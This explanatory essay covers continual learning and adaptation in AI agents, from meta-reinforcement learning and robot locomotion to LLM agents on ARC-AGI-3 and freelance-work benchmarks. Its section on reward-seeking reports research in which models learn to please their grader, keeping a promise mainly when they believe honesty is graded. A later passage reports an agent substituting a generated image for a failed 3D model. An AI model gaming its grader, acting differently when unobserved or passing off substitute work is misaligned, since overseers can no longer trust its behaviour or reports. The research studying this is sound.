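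In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. Dohare and colleagues' experiments don't establish this, because they tested whether networks could keep learning. In the test with 100 kinds of object, they kept the old pictures in training so that forgetting would play no part. Another of Sutton's ideas bears on forgetting more directly. In *The Oak Architecture*, the agent learns a separate step size for each weight, so a weight that many skills depend on could change slowly while others remain free to change.

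The big world hypothesis implies that forgetting can't be eliminated entirely. An agent with room for ten keys has to discard one to learn an eleventh, so at best it can choose well which one to discard.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

A network whose weights never change can neither forget nor lose plasticity. According to the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton's objection to today's large language models is that they can't learn on the job, so continual learning will require a new architecture however large they become. The host replied that language models might serve as a foundation for learning from experience. In a later essay on the podcast's site, he argued that imitating people and learning from experience complement each other.

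The reply is strongest for a pretrained model with a memory. Its weights already encode what keys and locks are. In a new building it lacks only a handful of facts, which it can store in memory and read before it acts. A note that the door now takes the blue key can change the model's behaviour immediately, leaves its other skills intact, and is easy to delete if the lock changes back. An external memory can also grow, so a new fact need not overwrite an old one. On this view, the weights need updating only occasionally.

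Occasional updates are already common practice. Dohare and colleagues say that the usual way to incorporate substantial new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on both the old and new data, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. For systems that work with people, Gazi and colleagues recommend repeated rounds in which the agent learns while in use, with researchers analysing the data and revising the algorithm between rounds. These revisions can handle changes that weight updates alone cannot. For example, if a new sensor becomes available to a health app, someone has to add it to the state before the agent can learn to use it.

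Memory substitutes for learning better in some tasks than in others. An agent can use a note to choose the right key, but in Singh and colleagues' experiments, notices of a change recovered only part of the lost performance. A note that the floor is now slippery would not help the ant unless its network had already learned to walk on slippery floors. With fixed weights, the network would need to have learned in advance a suitable gait for each kind of floor the ant might meet, and a way to identify the current floor from the ant's last few steps.

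## Policies trained across many environments so that they adapt

Training a network in many different environments can prepare it for change even if its weights stay fixed afterward. How much this helps with changes not included in training depends on what the network learns from the variety.

### Domain randomization

In domain randomization, the designer draws the simulator's settings at random for each episode. For a walking robot, these might include floor friction, body mass and motor strength. Training maximizes the policy's average return over all the settings. This is the objective of the epistemic POMDP, except that the designer chooses the distribution of environments instead of deriving it from evidence.

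The usual purpose of training a policy across many environments is to move it from a simulator to a real machine. No simulator is exact, but if the simulated settings vary widely enough, the real robot may behave much like one of the simulated ones. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, describe this as an effective way to train walking robots, but point out that most such policies are trained on a narrow range of settings for one robot. These policies also remember only the last few hundred milliseconds.

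A policy with too little memory to identify its environment has to use one behavior that does reasonably well across all of them. Suppose a robot that takes long steps gets a reward of 10 on half of all floors and 0 on the other half, where it falls, while short steps get 6 everywhere. If the policy can't tell the floors apart, it should always take short steps, because long ones average only 5. A policy that identifies the floor from its first few steps can average close to 8, the mean of 10 and 6.

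### Learning inside the network's memory

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a policy over many tasks so that the policy itself learns within each new task. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Their method works as follows:

1. The training program draws a task at random, and the agent spends $n$ episodes on it.
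2. At every step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward for that action and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended.
3. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next. The program clears it only when it draws a new task.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all $n$ episodes.

Because the objective is total reward across episodes, a failure in the first episode is worthwhile if the agent learns enough from it to do better in the rest. In one experiment, the agent looks for a target in a maze that stays the same for several episodes. The best strategy is to search the maze efficiently once and then walk straight to the target in later episodes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has to program this exploration, because it follows from the objective.

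The agent thus learns at two speeds. Its weights change slowly over many tasks and store general knowledge about them, while its hidden state changes at every step and stores what the agent has learned about the current task. After training, the agent will still learn new tasks even if the designer freezes the weights.

Suppose the grid has a yellow, a blue and a red key. In training, exactly one of them opens the door, each with equal probability, and the same key works for ten episodes. In each episode the agent can try one key or two together, but trying two never works. A policy without memory opens the door in a third of its episodes on average, or about 3.3 out of ten. A policy with memory can try the keys in turn and then keep using the one that works. Its first success is equally likely to come in the first, second or third episode, so it succeeds 10, 9 or 8 times, for an average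 of 9.

Duan and colleagues tested how close a trained network gets to the best possible learner on a similar problem. The agent repeatedly chooses among several levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. The Gittins index is a formula for the best trade-off between exploring and collecting reward when future rewards are discounted, and UCB1 is a standard rule that picks the lever with the highest optimistic estimate. The total rewards were as follows:

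| Levers | Choices | Random | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network learned a strategy from reward alone that was about as good as the ones mathematicians had designed, but it fell 5% short of the Gittins index in the hardest case. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, it matched the index. So the network could represent the better strategy, but the reward-based training algorithm had failed to find it.

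The pattern was similar in random MDPs with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned a total reward of 156, compared with 150 for the best hand-designed algorithm. It did worse than the best hand-designed algorithm over 100 episodes, earning 1,914 compared with 1,974.

### Why the ideal result is Bayesian inference

The agent does not know which task $M$ it faces, but its history $h$ of observations, actions and rewards is evidence. Training averages over tasks, so among all the occasions on which the agent has history $h$, each task occurs with a frequency given by Bayes' rule:

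$$p(M \mid h) = \frac{p(M)\, P(h \mid M)}{\sum_{M'} p(M')\, P(h \mid M')}$$

Here $p(M)$ is the share of training tasks of type $M$, and $P(h \mid M)$ is the probability that task $M$ would produce the observations and rewards in $h$, given the agent's actions. After history $h$, a plan's average reward is therefore the sum of its rewards in each task, weighted by $p(M \mid h)$. A policy with the highest possible average return must choose the plan that maximises this sum after every history that can occur in training. It need not calculate the sum explicitly, but its choices must match those of an agent that does.

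In the key example, each of the three keys starts with a one-third probability of fitting. If the yellow key fails, the probability rises to one half for each of the other two. If the blue key then fails, the agent can infer that the red key fits before trying it. The training distribution serves as the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence.

### A lock that needs two keys

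Now the agent meets a door that opens only with the yellow and blue keys together. A lock that needs two keys is one of NovGrid's ready-made novelties. The agent tries each of the three keys once, and none opens the door. No training task could have produced this history, so every term in Bayes' rule is zero and the formula gives 0/0.

The result is more informative if the right key sometimes sticks in training and fails 5% of the time. Three failures are then unlikely but possible. After the agent has tried each key $k$ times without success, all three single-key hypotheses have become less likely by the same factor, $0.05^k$, so each still has a probability of one third. The agent expects a 32% chance of success from any single key and none from two together, and it goes on trying single keys forever. If $q$ is the prior probability of the two-key lock, its probability after $k$ rounds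 is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,0.05^k}$$

| Failed rounds | If $q$ = 0 | If $q$ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 14% |
| 5 | 0 | 76% |
| 6 | 0 | 98% |

Even a tiny prior probability is enough, because evidence multiplies it. A probability of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. (In practice, a network would hardly learn to handle a two-key lock from one training task in a million, so the second column also describes an ideal agent.)

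The same thing can happen with a familiar lock. In this training, the lock never changed during the ten episodes, so once the yellow key has opened the door, the ideal agent treats yellow as certain to fit. If the lock then switches to blue, the agent treats every failure as a stuck key and tries yellow again. To prepare it for the switch, the designer would have to include locks in training that change partway through. Critics of meta-learning conclude that it only replaces one closed world with a larger one.

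### What real networks do outside their training tasks

The argument about zero probabilities applies to an exact Bayesian agent, and a real network is not one. A network produces some action for every history, including histories that never occurred in training, for which the training objective does not determine the action. Suppose one network has learned to cycle through the three single keys, and another has learned to try whatever it has not yet tried, starting with single keys. Both earn the same reward in training, but only the second will eventually try two keys together. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two training produces.

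*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* traces a line of work from RL² to DeepMind's 2023 Adaptive Agent (AdA). AdA trained in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world where tasks differ in their layout, their goal and the rules for what happens when objects meet. For instance, two objects might turn into a third when they touch, and the agent may have to discover this by experiment. DeepMind tested both AdA and people on hand-designed tasks that AdA had not trained on. With its weights fixed, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as fast as the people did.

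AdA's fast adaptation was strong evidence at the time that meta-reinforcement learning works on a large scale. But AdA adapted this quickly only after very long training in the same world, and its test tasks combined the same kinds of objects and rules as its training tasks. A lock that needs two keys would probably have been an ordinary task for AdA, because XLand's rules already let objects combine. Its success therefore shows how much a designer can achieve by training an agent on a wide range of tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would handle tasks outside that range.

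### Robots with damaged and unfamiliar bodies

LocoFormer provides better evidence on that point. Liu and colleagues trained one network to control about 100,000 simulated robots that a program had generated. The robots had two or four legs, with or without wheels, and varied widely in their joints, mass and motor control. None was an exact copy of a commercial robot. The network is a transformer that uses a stored record of recent steps, covering up to about 18 seconds in one configuration. The record is kept after a fall, so the robot can use what it learned in one attempt during the next. The record contains states and actions but not rewards, which is an advantage outside the simulator, where rewards may not be available.

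They then tested the network in simulation on ten real robot designs that it had not trained on, each in 1,000 environments with rough ground. The scores show how far each robot moved towards a random goal, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | G1 (humanoid) | TRON1 (two legs, no ankles) | Spot (four legs) | Average of ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
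| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Transformer with short memory and a description of the body | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Separate policy trained on each robot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The recurrent network, the same type as the one in RL², did poorly despite identical training, so varied training is not enough if the network can't use its history. The fourth row suggests that a description of the body does not fully replace a longer memory. The unstable TRON1 typically fell in its first attempts and gained the most from five seconds of practice.

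On real robots, the team made changes that training had not included:

- They locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot. It tipped forward at first, then shifted its weight onto the other three legs and was walking again after two or three seconds.
- They cut off a robot's lower legs. It stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds, then found that large swings of the thigh moved it forward.
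- They locked the wheels of a rolling robot, which switched to walking. When they unlocked the wheels, it went back to rolling.
- They made a robot without ankle motors walk on two legs. It fell on the first attempt and was walking stably by the third.

LocoFormer walked on three legs, although none of the simulated robots it trained on did. An agent whose beliefs covered only the training robots would have given a three-legged body a probability of zero, so the result supports the view that networks can generalise beyond their training tasks.

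It is less clear how far beyond the training conditions the robots can adapt. A locked knee is a new condition, but it resembles a joint with a very narrow range or very stiff control, and training varied both. Training also disturbed the robots while they were moving, so the network had learned that a body can change partway through. The goal was always to move as commanded, and the format of observations and actions never changed. The real-world tests are demonstrations without success rates. A two-key lock may be harder because the agent gets no partial success, whereas a robot on three legs can sense at every step whether it is tipping less.

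Training on this much variety takes a lot of computation. LocoFormer needed about 500 times as much as a policy for one robot, although the amount per robot was small. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that people designed the space of robots by hand, which may be hard to do for other skills.

### When the memory is out of date

Such agents avoid catastrophic forgetting because their weights don't change, but their memories can still mislead them. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey agents that adapt through a policy of the form

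$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed},$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation and the context $C_t$ is whatever record of experience the network receives with it, such as past actions and rewards, demonstrations or summaries. In a task that stays the same, a longer record is simply more evidence. In a changing environment, part of the record describes a world that no longer exists. The agent has to infer the current rules and also decide which of its memories still bear on them.

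Deleting old memories only partly solves the problem, because earlier conditions may return. If the lock alternates between yellow and blue, the record of yellow successes is misleading during a blue period but useful again when yellow returns. The right response also depends on what has changed. For example, old records of where actions led remain valid if the reward changes, but not if the controls change, because the same commands then have different effects.

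Run and Ding argue that the usual tests miss these problems. Researchers commonly give an agent a task it has not trained on and check whether it improves as its record grows. A good result shows that the agent can learn a new task from an empty memory, but not that it can recover when the task changes and its memory is full of evidence for the old rules. They recommend changing the task during the test and measuring recovery, dynamic regret and the harm done by outdated memories. The robot with the locked wheels faced a small test of this kind, since it had to stop rolling and later start again. But its sensors continually reveal the state of the wheels, while an agent in the grid learns about the lock only when it tries a key.

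### Generating environments automatically

If adaptation depends on the variety of training environments, designers want more variety than they can create by hand. Generating levels at random wastes much of the training on ones that are trivial or impossible. Searching for levels where the agent scores badly is no better, because the search can produce levels where the goal is walled off and the agent can't reach it.

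PAIRED, a method from 2020, avoids this by training three networks together. A generator designs levels, and two agents play them. The generator's reward is the second agent's return minus the first agent's return, which serves as an estimate of the first agent's regret. With invented returns, four mazes might compare as follows:

| Maze | Second agent | First agent | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
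| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Long detour, after more training | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The generator is rewarded for mazes that are solvable but that the first agent can't yet solve, so it gains nothing from impossible mazes or easy ones. Once the first agent has mastered these mazes, the generator has to find others, so the difficulty rises with the agent's ability. However, the estimate depends on how capable the second agent is. If neither agent can solve a solvable maze, it looks the same as an impossible one.

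*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends the idea to two-player games with a method called MAESTRO. A level's difficulty can depend on the opponent. For example, a corridor might be dangerous only against an opponent that waits at the end of it. The hardest combination of level and opponent therefore may not include the level or the opponent that is hardest on its own. MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents, stores the levels on which the learner has high regret against each one, and trains the learner on combinations of opponents and levels. As training went on, the levels it chose had denser walls in a laser-tag game and more sharp turns in a racing game.

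Samvelyan also used a search for high regret to test TiZero, a finished policy that plays a football video game. The search altered the positions of the players and the ball, and kept those in which another policy did much better than TiZero. One of the cases it found involves the offside rule. A search like this can reveal a policy's weaknesses before deployment, without anyone having to guess where they are.

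Automatic generation finds difficult combinations that a designer would have overlooked, but the designer still decides what the generator can vary. A generator that can set the number of keys a lock needs will start to produce two-key locks as soon as the agent does badly on them, while one that can only move walls and change colours never will. Letting a language model write new environments could widen the range of environments, and Liu and colleagues suggest this for robots.

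### What varied training selects for

The number of training environments also affects which strategies an agent learns. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes, divided evenly among its environments. A trick that works in only one environment takes 100 episodes in that environment to learn, while a general strategy takes 5,000 episodes in any mixture of environments. With ten environments, the agent can learn all ten tricks within the first 1,000 episodes, long before it has mastered the general strategy. With 1,000 environments, each gets only ten episodes, so the agent learns none of the tricks but still has time to learn the general strategy.

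An agent trained on many locks learns to try each key in turn. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The framework predicts that training on more varied environments, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that.

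Reward-seeking could be useful in every environment because every environment has a reward. When everything else varies, the presence of a grader may stay constant, as the coin's position did in CoinRun.

The essay *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this process. In each simulated environment, a model either reasons about reward or relies on a skill specific to that environment. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common and gets more practice, and some of the improvement carries over to similar environments. Adding environments makes reasoning about reward more likely to become the dominant approach, assuming that it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more environments this takes.

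The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed advantage. One commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well across environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. The argument from variety therefore supports general strategies as a class. It supports reward-seeking in particular only if thinking about the grader earns more reward than thinking about the task, which is plausible mainly where the grader makes exploitable mistakes. The model also omits the difficulty of learning or using either approach.

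### Measuring reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do the task behave alike whenever the grader rewards the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They made two copies of a language model and trained each on invented articles and papers. According to one set of documents, the grader prefers a certain style of program code and the developer prefers the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. The measure is the difference between the copies:

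$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}(\text{developer prefers } f)$$

where each rate is how often a copy uses style $f$ instead of its opposite. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap. Both sets of documents mention both styles, so a model that uses a style merely because it has read about it should have a gap near zero.

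They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, whether the opposing preference belonged to users or to the developer. The gap stayed small when the conflict in the documents was between two authorities other than the grader.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model promises not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. An early version behaved much the same whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A late version was far more likely to keep its promise if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For such a model, a change in how people check its work is a change in the environment. Højmark and colleagues point out that its good behaviour may not last if oversight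 changes or it realises that nobody is grading it.

To check the measure, they applied it to models with known dispositions. In an open model that other researchers had trained to exploit its graders, the average gap for one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. On a set of short programming tasks, models trained to flatter the user, the grader or the developer each showed the largest gap for the one they were trained to flatter.

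The measure therefore seems sound, but the growth over training may not occur in other models. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for this result to show which feature of o3's training caused it.

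Neither experiment tests the prediction about variety, because both compared models that differed in the amount of reinforcement learning rather than the number of environments. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test. Researchers would build a set of environments in which reasoning about reward is known to help, give a model a slight tendency towards such reasoning, and train copies of it on subsets of different sizes. If the prediction is right, a weaker initial tendency should be enough for reward-seeking to become dominant in copies trained on the larger subsets.

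## Language-model agents in environments they have never seen

A language model gets most of the variety in its training from text, while agents trained across many simulated environments get all of theirs from simulators that people built. The model has processed descriptions of locks, mazes, board games and broken machines before it takes its first action, so its training may have given it relevant information about an environment that nobody simulated for it.

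### From predicting text to taking actions

Companies make these agents in two main stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, and the result is a base model. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the form that developers use for mathematics and programming, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's final answer against the known one, or runs its code through tests, and returns a reward $r$ of 1 or 0. Training maximises the average reward

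$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big]$$

where $x$ is a task and $y$ is everything the model writes in response. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples.

An agent acts many times before anyone checks the result. In the set-up of Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, the agent chooses each action $a_t$ on the basis of a history $h_t$, which holds the task, every observation so far and the agent's own earlier actions:

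$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

An action can be a terminal command, a piece of code or a call to a search tool.

The weights normally stay fixed while the agent is in use, so what it learns about a new environment can affect its actions only through the history $h_t$, as in meta-reinforcement learning. Besides a record of events, a language model's history can include reasoning that the model writes before it acts, for instance that the yellow key has failed twice and the blue one is untried. The model can also keep notes and write programs that test ideas or search for a plan.

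### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that tests how well agents handle environments they have never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation hired game designers to invent the 135 games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves while the player thinks. The prompt instructs the model to win the game but doesn't explain what the actions do or what counts as winning.

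The games rely only on knowledge that the designers consider basic to all people, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so a game could not show a key. The designers also tried to make the games different from one another, and judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private games share few mechanics with them.

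Ten members of the public tried each candidate game for ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that "Humans score 100%", but this means only that some people can solve each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

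The score depends on how many actions an agent needs, because an agent could eventually solve some levels by trying everything. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline $h$. If the agent needs $a$ actions, it scores

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above full marks. Level 1 counts once towards the game's score, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first two of five levels, needs twice as many actions on the next two and never finishes the last. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or about 32%. An agent that finished every level but took 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline would score about the same. Thinking is free under this measure, since only moves in the game count.

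### Why the first agents failed

When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the language models the foundation tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the others scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. Simpler methods had done better in a preview contest the previous summer, although on only three hidden games. The winning entry scored 12.58% with a small image network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. It mostly searched for a winning combination, more efficiently than at random, rather than working out the rules.

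That spring, the foundation examined 160 recordings of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but never built a usable world model from it. In one game, Opus learned by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two into a plan to aim the container and then pour.

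The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. Pretraining was a handicap here because resemblance to a known game, which is informative in most text about games, became something like a shortcut in a game designed to resemble none of them.

Success could mislead them too. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character, which worked well enough for that level. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus kept a version of its old theory and never recovered. This resembles an agent that has often succeeded with the yellow key, except that Opus's rule had been wrong from the start.

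### What the agent can remember

By July, scores had begun to rise. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and finished five public games that no model had beaten before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and its developers suspected that something other than the model had caused the low score.

They found the cause in the harness, the program that passes observations to the model and its actions back to the game. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol still had its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for only about forty pictures.

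OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. With the same weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. News reports compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the public games are easier than the private ones used for the official scores.

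François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted the change in principle. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the test but allowing general settings available to every customer. Earlier experiments support his objection to test-specific harnesses. A harness that researchers had developed on three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

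The foundation now runs two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, took the test with both, at several settings for how much it reasons before each reply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the 55 private games used for testing commercial models:

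| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra hardly needed to reason more on each turn. Without it, extra effort helped a good deal, presumably because the model had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes. (It is odd that no reasoning beat low effort in the standard harness. Perhaps a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the reply, which the harness keeps.)

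The most widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

### Astra's notes and tools

Astra represented each unfamiliar game with a compact set of symbols. In one game, where the player adjusts coloured mechanisms, it numbered the mechanisms and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In another, it used one short line to record the turn, its position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes denser and more precise.

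In a separate test, the foundation let Astra run code, and Astra built a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for the rules of combat, one for moving patrols, and one that checked its predictions against what it saw. WorldCloner does something similar with its list of rules, but its designers had to supply the vocabulary for those rules, while Astra chose its own. If a prediction fails, Astra can rewrite a few lines without changing the rest of the program or any of the network's weights.

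With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has understood a game, it tends to play about as efficiently as a person or better. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after AI could finish the games.

Astra learned much faster than the grid agents, which needed hundreds of thousands of steps to adapt to one changed lock. Much of the difference comes from earlier training, since the grid agents had trained on one small world, while Astra had already learned from text and from other tasks. It also used far more computation per move. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, compared with about $13 for each game that a human tester attempted.

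### What the test leaves out

Several other models soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* records the following:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
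| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Official results can use either harness, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, so small gaps between models mean little. Large gaps remain between the leading models and smaller ones. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, solves 81.7% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, but scores 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Evidently, an agent that can infer a rule from the examples it is given may still do poorly when it has to find the examples itself.

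Developers may train for any public benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* says that this probably happened, intentionally or not, with the two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 once used the correct numbers for the colours in ARC puzzles without being told them. Developers could likewise generate thousands of imitation games and train on those. Memorised solutions are useless on the private games, but practice on imitations could still teach a model how such games tend to work, and the scores alone cannot show how much this happened.

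The foundation does not regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence. In its account of Astra's success, it says that the test has a narrow scope and format, and that the games' "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Determinism makes learning much faster. If an action always has the same effect in the same situation, one trial is enough to establish that effect. But it takes many trials to distinguish a lock that opens on 70% of attempts from one that opens on 60%. A closed-ended goal also lets the agent recognize when it has finished, and since two people have already solved every game, the agent can rely on a solution existing.

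The games also involve little of the kind of change that most of this subject is about. Later levels add new mechanics but rarely invalidate old rules, so the agent's memory seldom goes out of date. The score doesn't depend on whether a lesson from one game helps with the next. An agent whose weights are fixed during play can carry such a lesson into a later session only if its notes are saved or its developer trains it on the experience.

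### Real commissions

Fable 5.2 scores 97.7% on these games but does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

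ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index differ in too many ways besides realism to show that these agents adapt well in toy worlds and badly in the real one. ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with the median performer among ordinary people who had never played the game, while the Remote Labor Index compares them with professionals doing their usual work. The Remote Labor Index brief also states the goal, so an agent can fail without having misunderstood anything about its surroundings.

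Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers models from earlier in 2026, describes failures of this kind. Claude Fable 5 designed a ring whose prongs looked crudely rounded up close. GPT-5.5 was supposed to render a bathroom from its own 3D model, but the 3D model was misshapen, and it used an image generator to produce an attractive picture instead. Agents were too optimistic about their own work, and adding a second agent to criticise it improved the results. Agents were also weak at operating graphical software, but this weakness can't fully explain the later models' failures, since Opus 5.5 scores 87.2% on a test of computer use and still completes only about a fifth of the projects to a professional standard.

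Agents have improved quickly on this index too. When it came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Some of the remaining failures may come from poor adaptation, for instance when a project calls for an unfamiliar program, but the overall score doesn't distinguish these from failures caused by a lack of skill.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen old ones?

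Astra's developers used both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from its scores how much of its adaptability came from each. Other researchers have compared models before and after reinforcement learning, usually using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. This measures reliability when $k$ is 1 and comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all when $k$ is in the hundreds.

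Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the first and often reduced the second. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

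| Model | Success on A | Success on B | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | Nearly 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more useful, but the model now concentrates on solutions the base model already produced and has lost a rare one. Lucky guesses could in principle explain the base models' success at large $k$, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school-level problems that the base model seldom solved. For 24 of the problems, at least one chain of reasoning was valid.

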